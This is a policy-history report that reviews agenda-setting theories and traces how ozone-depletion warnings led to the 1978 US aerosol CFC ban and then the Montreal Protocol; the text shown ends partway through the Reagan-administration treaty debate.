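# How global risks first identified by experts reached public and political agendas: ozone depletion, climate change, pandemics, nuclear winter and advanced AI

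## How issues reach the agenda, and the theories to be tested

Ozone depletion, climate change, severe pandemics, nuclear winter and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are global risks that specialists described before most voters or governments took much notice. Ozone depletion is the thinning of the layer of ozone high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Nuclear winter is the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Warnings about advanced AI concern systems capable enough to do harm on a very large scale if people misuse or lose control of them.

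Political scientists study what happens to such warnings as part of agenda setting, the process by which a society and its government come to attend to some problems and not others. Much of the field grew out of a puzzle about timing. In *The Politics of Agenda-Building*, Cobb and Elder (1971) complained that the democratic theory of their day could not explain why an issue such as pollution lies dormant for years and then suddenly becomes a major controversy, although the grievance behind it is old. The timing is even harder to explain for a future risk, because at first people have only a forecast and no grievance.

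### Four steps from warning to law

When people say that an issue "got onto the agenda", they may mean several things. The earliest is expert concern, when researchers publish a warning and debate it among themselves. The public agenda is the set of issues that the public and the news media treat as important at a given time. The political agenda is the set of issues that governments and legislatures are actively considering, whether or not they then act. The last is a binding measure, which is a law, rule or treaty that obliges someone to act, rather than a declaration, study or promise.

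To measure the public agenda, researchers count news stories or use Gallup's long-running poll question about the most important problem facing the country. These two measures can give different results. *A Failure to Communicate* (Wolfe, Jones and Baumgartner, 2013) criticises earlier policy scholars for assuming that media attention and public attention are the same thing. To measure the political agenda, researchers usually look at legislative hearings and bills.

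American crime policy shows how the measures can rise together and then diverge. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, tracked press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named crime as the country's top problem, and congressional hearings on crime and justice. All three rose at once in the late 1960s, when there were riots in many cities. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. After 1968 the three measures stopped moving together. The researchers declined to say which had led the others, because each reinforced the rest.

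Issues do not have to take the steps in order. Communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, with little attention from top politicians, and they can adjust policy while the public pays no attention. But according to Baumgartner and colleagues, they rarely change it drastically. Drastic change requires an issue to reach the top level of politics, which in the United States means Congress and the president. Even there, opponents often weaken a reform before it passes.

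### Downs and the issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of how public attention rises and falls is by the American economist Anthony Downs. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he argued that public interest in domestic problems follows a regular course, driven more by people growing excited and then bored than by changes in the problem itself. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

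1. **The pre-problem stage.** A bad condition exists, and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public is not. Downs thought that conditions were usually far worse at this stage than by the time the public took an interest.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** A dramatic series of events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, makes the public suddenly aware of the problem. Other things can also set off the alarm. With it comes confidence that society can solve the problem quickly, partly because voters press politicians to say so.
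3. **Realising the cost of significant progress.** People gradually learn that a real solution would take a great deal of money and also sacrifices by large groups. Part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit someone, often millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and their owners want to keep driving.
4. **Gradual decline of intense public interest.** Some people lose heart, others push away a thought that threatens them, and others get bored. By then some newer issue has usually entered its own second stage.
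5. **The post-problem stage.** The issue passes into a long period of lesser attention, with occasional revivals.

The last stage differs from the first because governments create agencies and programmes while the public is watching, and these nearly always outlive the public's interest. Downs pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s, which was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central issue. People who cite Downs for the claim that attention fades tend to omit his conclusion that problems which have been through the cycle almost always receive more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover.

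He thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally share three features to some degree. First, most people suffer from the problem much less than some minority does; for many of the problems he had in mind, the sufferers were under 15 percent of the population. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer has them. Riots, for example, held attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes dropped when the pictures stopped.

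Downs briefly allowed for an exception. Sometimes new technology can remove part of a problem without restructuring society or taking benefits from anyone, though at some extra expense. He thought Americans begin by assuming that nearly every problem is of this kind, and are usually wrong. But when they are right, the third stage, which is the main reason for the decline, should lose much of its force. Within his theory, this exception is the basis for the idea that cheap solutions make policy possible.

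Downs's account only partly fits foreseen risks. He wrote about continuing problems whose victims' conditions had often improved by the time the public noticed. A forecast danger may have no victims yet and may worsen through all five stages. His first feature, a suffering minority, then has to mean something like "most people do not feel it now", which doesn't help distinguish between future risks because it is true of all of them.

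### Windows and focusing events

Downs explains why interest fades but says little about what governments do while it lasts. The political scientist John Kingdon addressed that question in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described three streams that run more or less independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem that government should deal with, because of a change in statistics, a disaster, or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists draft, criticise and revise proposals, often for years before any politician wants one. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the national mood, changes of personnel and pressure from organised groups.

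A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Someone has to join these three streams before the window closes. Kingdon called such a person or group a policy entrepreneur, who prepares a proposal in advance and pushes it when the window opens. A solution can therefore be older than the problem its backers eventually attach it to. If nobody has a workable proposal when the public becomes alarmed, the alarm may pass without producing a law.

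A weakness of the theory is that once a law has passed, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and some favourable politics, and conclude that a window was open. The informative cases are those in which one stream was clearly missing.

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied focusing events, which can open a window. He defined them as sudden, relatively uncommon events that do harm or reveal the possibility of greater future harm, and that policymakers and the public learn of at virtually the same time. He added that the harm falls mainly on a particular place or community. The timing is important to his argument because officials and established interests usually hear of a problem first, and can settle how to describe it before outsiders get involved. A sudden disaster removes that head start, and groups that have long wanted a change can use the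 disaster to show that current policy has failed.

Because the definition includes events that reveal greater harm, it covers some that injure few people or none. This also leaves it open to interpretation, since people can disagree about what an event reveals. A scientific discovery that surprises everyone on the same day might qualify, but a slow trend in a data series would not.

### Stability and competition

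Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones looked at eight American issues over the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), the outline of their later book, argued that policy tends to hold steady for long periods and then change fast in short bursts. In their account, a small set of officials and interested industries controls an issue during the quiet periods. They called this a policy monopoly, and a favourable public image protects it. That image can change, as it did for nuclear power, which Americans associated with electricity almost too cheap to bill for in 1955 and with danger two decades later. When an image turns, outsiders feel entitled to intervene and look for any venue that will hear them, such as a different committee, a court or a state government. Each success makes the next intervention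 easier, so a modest push can produce a large change. The new institutions stay in place after attention has gone, and a new period of stability begins around them.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk proposed that problems compete for scarce attention in public arenas such as news outlets and legislatures. Each arena has a limited "carrying capacity", because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days. Success in one arena helps a problem in the others, but a problem needs sustained drama to keep its place, and its promoters have to keep presenting it in new ways. As Geels and Penna (2015) summarise the model, a few problems gain "celebrity status", a larger number keep some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. The internet seems to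 have loosened these limits less than one might expect. *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (2008), a study of blogs, found that blogs added capacity and gave outsiders a better chance to be heard, but that only a few gained recognition as arenas, and bloggers still had to compete for coverage in the mainstream media.

Both the cycle model and the competition model have trouble explaining long-lasting issues. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) objected in *AIDS in the 1980s* that models in which a problem passes quickly through stages cannot explain why some issues stay in the news for years. They raised a similar objection to the competition model, because if issues compete so fiercely for space, it is hard to see how one can hold its place for so long. The objection is especially strong for global risks that develop slowly.

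### Two early tests

Downs based his cycle on his own impressions, not on measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tried to measure it. Peters and Hogwood used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory, to code every change they could find in the structure of the federal government between March 1933 and July 1982, a total of 2,071. Each was an initiation (a new organisation), a succession (one organisation replacing another) or a termination. They sorted the changes by policy area and decade, and treated many changes in an area during a decade as a sign of political attention to it.

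Almost every area had at least one clear peak. The peak decade accounted for 67 percent of all changes in environmental organisations, compared with 29 percent in natural resources, where changes were spread most evenly. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health and energy in the 1970s. After the first burst, governments mostly reworked existing organisations. In commerce, successions rose from 38 percent of changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

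Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's claim that issues settle at a higher level after their peak than before it. They could use only policy areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, because their data for the others covered no decades on one side of the peak. They reported that activity in defence, international affairs, welfare, education and transport was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

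The evidence for Downs's higher plateau is weaker than that average suggests. Their own table puts the peak for education in the 1970s, which leaves no later period to compare. Housing, which did peak in the 1940s, is missing from the list. The table's 1930s column covers less than seven years and its 1970s column twelve and a half, which makes later activity look greater. Dividing the counts by the years in each period gives a mixed result. Defence rose from about 1.9 changes a year before its peak to 4.6 after it, and welfare from about 1.0 to 2.0, with a smaller rise in international affairs. Transport fell from about 2.2 to 1.8, and housing from 2.3 to 1.5. The rise in defence, the strongest case, owes a lot to the Cold War.

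The comparison with public opinion is more reliable. Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 to identify twelve policy areas that people had named as the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas and in the following decade in four. It peaked before public concern only in welfare. The pattern was weaker for new organisations alone, which peaked before public concern in three areas. Peters and Hogwood conceded that decades are a coarse unit for this comparison. Organisations are also an imperfect measure of policy. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for instance, had changed its approach to the environment without much change in its structure.

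They also noticed that Downs never made clear whether the public discovers the cost of a solution before or after the government responds. If it is after, programmes and agencies already exist, and they do not dissolve when people lose interest. A surge of attention could thus have lasting effects if it produces a law before the public learns the cost, but might leave nothing if the public learns the cost first.

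For his test in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland coded witness testimony at congressional hearings on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to see who spoke after an event and what they talked about. The effects differed by type of event, largely because of who had organised beforehand. An established community of scientists and engineers used each new earthquake to argue for measures that would reduce future damage. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and witnesses tended to talk about relief for the places hit. After oil spills and nuclear accidents, environmental groups and industry fought over what the event meant as well as what to do.

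Hearings show that an issue has moved on the political agenda, but they fall short of a binding measure. The four dangers Birkland studied had all already produced real events, most of them several times. Birkland found that an event needs an organised group to make use of it, but this result does not show what such a group can achieve without an event.

### What the theories predict for a risk not yet felt

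Each of these theories is harder to apply to a risk that experts foresee before it does visible harm, because most of the usual prompts for public and political attention are missing. The table shows what each theory implies in such a case and what kind of history would count against it.

| Theory | Prediction for a foreseen risk | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Downs: issue-attention cycle | The public ignores the experts until something dramatic happens, then loses interest as the cost becomes plain. Attention settles above its old level. | Interest that lasts or grows after people know the cost; interest that collapses before cost comes up; a return to the starting level |
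| Kingdon: streams and windows | A binding measure passes only when a workable proposal is ready at a moment of public concern and favourable politics. | A major measure with one stream plainly missing |
| Birkland: focusing events | Warnings alone move legislatures little. An event moves them if a group stands ready to use it. | Strict measures with no prior event; a striking event and well-organised advocates, with no effect on the agenda |
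| Baumgartner and Jones: stability and sudden change | Specialists and industry keep policy steady for years. Then the image of the activity changes and policy jumps. | Rules that tighten smoothly as the evidence accumulates |
| Hilgartner and Bosk: competition | Attention depends on fresh drama and on rival news more than on the size of the danger. | Coverage that follows the scientific evidence, whatever else is happening |

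The theories disagree on some points. Downs expects the public to lose interest in a problem because of the cost of solving it, whereas Hilgartner and Bosk argue that a newer problem can displace it before anyone has considered the cost. An advocate would therefore need a cheaper solution if Downs is right, and new material if Hilgartner and Bosk are. Kingdon and Birkland differ on how much an event matters. For Kingdon, a disaster is one of several things that can open a policy window, and an election may do so just as well.

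None of the five theories gives much weight to the messenger, the person or body from whom the public or policymakers hear of a risk. Kingdon's entrepreneurs come closest, but their defining traits are persistence and a ready proposal, and a trusted scientist or politician may have neither. This report therefore has to judge the idea that trusted messengers move policy from the histories themselves, alongside the two other proposed triggers, dramatic events and cheap solutions.

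These theories grew out of the study of American domestic politics. Scholars have since applied Baumgartner and Jones's account to other democracies, but a treaty on a global risk needs several governments to take up the same issue at roughly the same time. A handful of cases cannot show how often that happens, but they can disprove a general claim. For example, one strict law passed before any visible harm would refute the view that governments act only after a disaster. The most useful evidence in each history is therefore the order of events, down to the year and sometimes the month.

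## Spray cans and the first CFC bans, 1974 to 1984

In March 1978, three American agencies banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from most spray cans. Chemists had predicted less than four years earlier that these gases would thin the ozone layer, but nobody had observed this by the time of the ban. The ban is therefore a direct test of the view that governments act on a danger only after a disaster.

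CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Researchers at General Motors developed them around 1930 as refrigerants, because the gases then in use were toxic, flammable or corrosive. CFCs had none of these faults, which also made them good propellants for hair spray and deodorant. Hadly (2018), in *Making America great again requires acting on scientific knowledge*, recalls reading in the *New Yorker* that aerosol products had grown from 4.5 million cans in 1947 to 2.3 billion in 1968.

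### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ultraviolet sunlight constantly splits oxygen molecules (O₂) into single atoms, each of which joins another O₂ to form ozone (O₃). Other natural reactions remove ozone, and *Stratospheric ozone depletion* (Rowland, 2006) explains how CFCs upset the balance between formation and removal.

1. A CFC molecule escapes into the air. Near the ground almost nothing removes it, because sunlight there passes straight through it, it barely dissolves in rain and it does not react with other gases.
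2. After years or decades of drifting, it reaches a height of about 30 kilometres. Most of the ozone now lies below it, and strong ultraviolet light breaks off a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom away from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes loose again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The last two steps then repeat. A chlorine atom destroys about a thousand ozone molecules before it reacts with methane and forms hydrogen chloride. This stops the destruction only until another reaction frees the chlorine. In the mid-1970s Rowland and his colleague Mario Molina calculated that the two main CFCs would last between 40 and 150 years in the atmosphere. Ozone loss would therefore continue long after people stopped releasing the gases, so a government that waited to see serious damage could not quickly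 undo it.

Less ozone lets more ultraviolet-B, the sunlight that burns skin and damages the DNA in its cells, reach the ground. Hoffmann and Klauder, in *Fluorocarbons*, the environmental impact statement that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) completed in February 1978, cited a rule that 1 percent less ozone leads to about 2 percent more cases of the common skin cancers. This is because each 1 percent of ozone lost lets through about 2 percent more of the damaging light, and each 1 percent more light adds about 1 percent to the number of cases. Researchers had estimated the second figure largely by comparing cancer rates at different latitudes, and the combined figure ranged from 0.7 to 5 percent. The common skin cancers rarely kill, and the United States had about 300,000 new cases and 1,500 deaths a year. Melanoma is rarer and much more dangerous, but its link to sunlight was harder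 to establish.

### The dispute over supersonic aircraft

Some Americans had already heard of the ozone layer through a dispute over a supersonic airliner, whose development the government was funding in the late 1960s. Environmentalists objected to its sonic boom and argued that its exhaust would thin the ozone layer. According to Lambright (2005), in *NASA and the Environment*, James McDonald of the University of Arizona was one scientist who took up the ozone argument and testified before Congress. His opponents used his study of reports of unidentified flying objects to discredit him. Harold Johnston, a chemist at Berkeley, was harder to dismiss. In 1971 the *New York Times* obtained a draft in which he warned that a fleet of such aircraft could deplete ozone enough to cause blindness.

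Congress cancelled the project that year. Ozone was one objection among several, so the cancellation is weak evidence that the warning changed policy. But the dispute led to a four-year federal research programme on the stratosphere, which gave scientists much of the knowledge they needed to judge the next warning. A review by Resources for the Future, written after the spray-can ban, reported that scientists no longer expected high-flying aircraft to destroy much ozone.

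### How spray cans became an issue

Molina and Rowland, both at the University of California, Irvine, published their CFC paper in *Nature* in June 1974. They later recommended a worldwide ban on making and releasing the gases. The paper got little public attention at first, but journalists and environmental groups took it up within months.

The most persistent group was the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an organisation of environmental lawyers and scientists. In November 1974 it petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission for an immediate ban on CFC sprays. It could cite a forecast by Michael McElroy of Harvard that ozone would fall by 10 percent within 15 years and skin cancer would rise by 20 percent, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975). The article also stated that ozone had been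 dropping sharply since 1971, but the case for a ban did not depend on this claim. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, scientists did not report the predicted loss in the upper stratosphere until the late 1980s.

Spray cans made a good target because they used more than half of the CFCs consumed in the United States and released the gas with every use, whereas refrigerators leaked it slowly or released it when scrapped. They were also familiar, and National Geographic (2013) puts the average American household's stock at 30 to 40 cans. About 43 million people watched a 1974–75 episode of the comedy *All in the Family* in which Mike tells his wife Gloria that her hair spray is destroying the ozone, and gives this as a reason not to have children. No survey ties the episode to later sales, but it brought the theory to people who did not read scientific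 journals.

In June 1975 Johnson Wax, which NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* ranks as the fifth-largest US maker of aerosol sprays, announced that it had stopped using CFCs. It bought full-page newspaper advertisements and labelled its cans as CFC-free. SC Johnson's *Taking CFCs Out of Aerosols* describes the decision as a matter of principle that infuriated rival executives, but also mentions that switching to propane and isobutane, which were among the cheapest gases available, saved the company millions of dollars. Johnson Wax had less to lose than some competitors because household products such as cleaners and waxes accounted for only about 6 percent of CFC propellant releases, while hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants accounted for 75 percent. It did give up its antiperspirant business in Britain, where it led the market.

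Oregon passed the first state ban in the same month. In April 1975, a witness had told a Nevada Assembly committee that manufacturers could simply switch to another gas (Nevada Legislature, *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes*, 1975). By early 1978, at least 29 states had considered some kind of measure, but only Oregon and Minnesota had banned the sale of CFC sprays.

### The industry's objections

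CFC makers, led by DuPont, argued that nobody should regulate an $8 billion industry on the basis of a calculation. Critics of the theory also objected that CFCs, being much heavier than air, could not reach the stratosphere. But air currents mix gases of all weights to well above the ozone layer. In 1975 two research groups sent up balloons carrying containers that opened at set heights. The amount of CFC they collected fell with altitude almost exactly as Rowland and Molina had calculated, which showed that CFCs reached the stratosphere and that ultraviolet light was breaking them down.

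The second point was that some undiscovered process might remove CFCs lower in the atmosphere. This was harder to answer because nobody can test directly for an unknown process. Researchers had to compare the quantity released over many years with the quantity still in the air. Rowland's group sampled air across a wide range of latitudes in 1979 and 1987, when the American ban was already in force, and found the gases accumulating as expected.

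The industry did best with the more general argument that the case against CFCs was unproven. The Attic's *How the World Saved the Planet* (2025) quotes a spokesman for the Aerosol Education Council as saying, "All we have are assumptions." Rowland replied that the industry's belief in the safety of CFCs was also a hypothesis, with no data behind it. For about two years, though, the government mostly sided with the industry. The Ford administration wanted research before regulation, and in 1975 Congress gave NASA $7.5 million for research. That summer the Consumer Product Safety Commission rejected NRDC's petition because it could not tell whether the theory was correct. The FDA turned down a second petition in September, saying it would wait for the National Academy of Sciences.

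### The decision to regulate

In June 1975 a federal task force concluded that the government should restrict CFCs unless new evidence removed the cause for concern. It suggested January 1978 as a reasonable date for the restrictions to take effect, provided the National Academy of Sciences confirmed its assessment.

In September 1976 the Academy estimated that continued releases at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7 percent of the ozone layer, with a range of 2 to 20 percent. According to Resources for the Future, the loss would begin at about 0.1 percent a year and total 3.5 percent after half a century. The Academy thought regulation "almost certain to be necessary" at some point, but advised waiting up to two years for better measurements because so short a delay would do little damage to the ozone layer.

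The agencies accepted the science but rejected the advice. On October 12, 1976, Russell Train, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), announced that the government would begin phasing out non-essential uses of CFCs. Hoffmann and Klauder wrote that the agencies thought further study would help but was not worth the risk when the sprays offered only convenience. On worst-case assumptions, they projected that stopping all releases of the two main CFCs in 1980 instead of 1978 would add only 0.43 percent to American cases of the common skin cancers over the next century, but that this would be more than 200,000 people.

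The researchers got most of their two years anyway, because the agencies took until March 1978 to finish the rules. Under the schedule in EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978), manufacturers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays that October and stop filling cans in December, and could not ship old stock across state lines after April 1979. Some medical inhalers, aircraft maintenance sprays and a few other products were exempt.

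This sequence refutes the strong claim that binding measures require a disaster. Calling the *Nature* paper a focusing event does not easily rescue the claim, because the public and policymakers did not learn of the paper all at once, and two agencies refused to act even after they knew of it. A narrower version of Birkland's argument holds up better. With only a warning to go on, the national legislature voted for research and reports, and agencies imposed the ban using powers they already held or had just acquired under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Oregon's legislature does not fit this pattern.

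The agencies acted soon after the Academy endorsed the theory, which was by then more than two years old. Train made his announcement within a month of the endorsement. Officials had tied their decisions to the Academy's verdict in advance, so its report probably determined when they acted, even though they ignored its recommendation on timing.

### Why CFC use fell before the ban

By the time the ban took effect, much of the reduction had already happened. The EPA reported that CFC releases from aerosols had fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The 1977 figure is less certain than it looks, because the FDA's statement derived it from manufacturers' reports of a 40 percent drop in their propellant sales over three years.

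Consumers, firms that switched early and the expectation of regulation all contributed to the decline in CFC use. American production of the two main CFCs fell by about 20 percent in 1975, a drop of roughly 160 million pounds from more than 800 million, in the year before the government proposed any ban. Worried shoppers cannot account for the whole drop, because the figure includes refrigerants and the economy was in recession. Still, the timing suggests that a large part of the decline came before firms had a definite federal rule to prepare for.

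Expected regulation must have mattered more after October 1976. Hoffmann and Klauder attributed the overall fall to public concern and to an intensive industry advertising campaign in 1977 for other kinds of dispenser, but by then every manufacturer knew that a ban was coming. People did not necessarily give up sprays as CFC use fell. The EPA told consumers that they might notice no difference, because many producers had already switched to other gases or to pumps. Public concern seems to have started the decline, and cheap substitutes let firms respond while still selling sprays. No available figures show precisely how much each factor contributed.

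### Why action stopped

The ban dealt with the easiest part of the problem. In 1973 propellants made up 62 percent of American releases of CFCs and related gases, but American sprays accounted for only about 30 percent of worldwide releases. The ban did not cover refrigeration, solvents or foams. In October 1978 the EPA expected to decide on these uses during the following year, but its *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists no measure between the spray-can ban and September 1987.

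Few other countries did even this much. Sweden passed an aerosol ban in January 1978, to take effect in June 1979. Canada negotiated a voluntary cut while it prepared regulations, and the Netherlands required warning labels. International meetings achieved little. The United Nations conference in Washington in March 1977 had a mandate to review the problem and coordinate research (UNEP, 1979), but not to negotiate controls.

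The official American forecast of ozone loss was getting worse when the EPA missed its deadline for a decision on refrigeration, so less alarming findings do not explain the stall well. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that an Academy panel had more than doubled its estimate of the eventual loss, to 16.5 percent, though a British government report called such estimates of doubtful significance. By 1982 the estimate had fallen to 5 to 7 percent, and *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* says that the issue then faded from public consciousness.

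Cost explains the early delay better. A household could replace a spray can with a pump or a stick, but refrigerator coolant had no equally cheap replacement. The public's loss of interest does not quite fit Downs's cycle, in which people tire of a problem once they learn what solving it would cost them. Americans had not yet faced that cost, and many may have thought the ban had solved the problem.

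Politics then made a revival unlikely. Anne Gorsuch, whom President Reagan put in charge of the EPA in May 1981, was hostile to much of the agency's work. Mother Jones (2018) reports that by September she had cut 3,200 jobs and 22 percent of the budget. Some officials also took the spray-can ban as a reason not to act alone again. A later memo in the Reagan Library (2024) complained that Europe still used CFC propellants and claimed that unilateral American action had not reduced emissions. In fact, emissions from American aerosols had fallen, though emissions from other countries and other uses could still offset that reduction.

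NRDC eventually sued the EPA for failing to propose further rules, and a State Department memo was still discussing the case in July 1986. By then British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole. Before that discovery, a forecast and a respected scientific body had been enough to remove CFCs from products that people could easily replace, but not from refrigerators and foams. High costs, foreign inaction and an unsympathetic administration all stood in the way, so the stall does not prove that only a disaster could have moved the government further.

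## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol, 1985 to 1990

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every southern spring. Twenty-eight months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve their use of CFCs, and in 1990 they agreed to stop using them altogether. These dates only partly support the view that the discovery ended the stall of the early 1980s and produced the treaty.

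*The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) gives the main diplomatic dates, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives the dates for DuPont.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Thirty-four countries agree on the Vienna Convention, which sets up cooperation on research but limits no chemical. |
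| May 1985 | The British paper on the Antarctic hole appears in *Nature*. |
| September 1986 | DuPont comes out in favour of a limit on world CFC production. |
| December 1986 | Formal talks on a treaty with controls begin. |
| September 1987 | Twenty-four nations and the European Community sign the Montreal Protocol. |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel, a group of atmospheric scientists, ties the ozone loss to CFCs. DuPont promises to stop making them. |
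| January 1989 | The Protocol enters into force. |
| June 1990 | Governments meeting in London agree to end CFC production by 2000 and to set up a fund for poorer countries. |

### The discovery

The "hole" is a region of severely thinned ozone. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, explains that winds circling Antarctica trap air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Chlorine and bromine from industrial gases react with the cloud particles, and ozone disappears quickly once sunlight returns in spring. The computer models of the early 1980s left out these reactions and predicted a slow thinning over many decades. The speed and size of the loss therefore surprised even scientists who had studied CFCs for ten years.

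The ozone hole could have become known sooner. Several Antarctic stations recorded ozone losses of about 20 percent in 1981, and a satellite recorded low readings the following year. Japanese scientists published the first report in 1984 without recognising its importance. According to Andersen and colleagues, the scientists most involved in ozone policy were not following the Antarctic data closely because they did not expect a hole there. The British paper blamed CFCs without proof, and Joseph Farman, who co-wrote it, quickly organised news conferences to repeat the charge. NASA's images of a circular region around the South Pole then gave journalists a picture to print.

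### Did the hole produce the treaty?

Governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention two months before the British paper appeared, so the discovery of the hole did not prompt those negotiations. Popular retellings sometimes reverse the order. Works in Progress' *How we fixed the ozone layer* (2021), for example, presents the Convention as a result of the discovery. The official response was slow even after the paper came out. President Reagan asked the Senate to approve the Convention on September 4, 1985, in a message kept in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*. He did not mention Antarctica, and he said regulation "might in the future" become necessary.

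But the Protocol contained controls and the Convention did not, so the hole might still explain the difference. Maxwell and Briscoe think it largely does. They date the end of the stalemate to the spring of 1986, when environmental groups demanded immediate cuts and Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. David Doniger of NRDC warned of an emergency that would "make Chernobyl look like a trash fire at the county dump". In their view, the image of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could have, and so triggered political action while scientists were still arguing about the hole's cause.

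Yet advocates of controls in 1986 and 1987 relied mostly on the older forecasts of gradual loss. DuPont's scientists used models similar to those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The EPA estimated that production had to fall by 85 percent to stop chlorine accumulating in the air, a calculation that did not depend on the Antarctic findings. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the American Physical Society in 2001 that the science was still speculative during the talks. Nobody had yet measured the predicted thinning over the middle latitudes or any of the predicted harm.

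The hole may still have had an influence. Officials facing sceptical colleagues would naturally cite the evidence they could best defend, and nobody could yet explain the hole. It may have made people take seriously a forecast they had been ignoring since about 1980. This is a weaker claim than the usual one, and no document from the negotiations confirms it or rules it out.

The Antarctic findings had a clearer effect after the Montreal Protocol was signed. Soon after the signing, scientists reported that research aircraft had found chlorine monoxide in the air over Antarctica, which strongly suggested that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel confirmed the link and reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. DuPont announced its phase-out of CFCs within days. Governments had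 signed the treaty on the basis of a forecast, and with this confirmation they began to tighten it before it had entered into force.

### Scientists and diplomats

In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gave an "epistemic community" much of the credit for turning a forecast of ozone loss into a negotiating position. He used the term for a network of experts in several countries who share an understanding of a problem and of what to do about it. The members of this network were atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. They supplied governments and manufacturers with information, persuaded individuals and in some cases gained control of the channels through which decisions passed. Haas thought their most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, because this changed the situation for every other government and company. He based his account on more than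 35 interviews in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has its headquarters.

Some evidence supports him. From 1984, NASA, NOAA, WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and others ran a joint research effort, so governments with opposing positions were at least arguing from the same data. In 1987, UNEP brought modellers together to compare how different controls would affect the ozone layer. DuPont had its own atmospheric scientist, Mac McFarland, who later became the only industry member of the Ozone Trends Panel.

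But a network of this kind does not explain the timing very well. Scientists had been making much the same case during the stall, without success. Something else must have changed by 1986 to make people listen.

Diplomats had a clearer influence on how strict the treaty was. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist, ran UNEP and pushed for an agreement. The State Department and the EPA initially sought a 95 percent reduction in CFCs, while the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union resisted deep cuts. According to a letter from July 1987, two months before the signing, Canada, Norway and New Zealand openly backed the American position, Belgium and Denmark helped behind the scenes, and the Community's official stance was encouraging Japan and the Soviet Union to hold out. The letter appears in *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified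 documents. Haas notes that a committee of three member states drafted the Community's initial position and could support stricter controls when Britain was not one of the three, although Britain could still block them later.

### The fight inside the Reagan administration

American diplomats also had opponents within their own government. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led a group that included officials from the Commerce and Agriculture departments and the White House budget office. In early 1987, with talks already under way, the group reopened the question of whether the science justified any controls. Paul Gigot, a *Wall Street Journal* editorial writer then working at the White House, complained in a memo that the administration might find itself on the same side as Germany's Green Party.

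Under the American plan, countries would first freeze CFCs at 1986 levels, then cut them by 20 percent, and later by another 30 percent. Hodel's side mainly opposed the last cut. The State Department and the EPA replied that a treaty with only a 20 percent cut could be worse than none, because people would think they had dealt with the problem.

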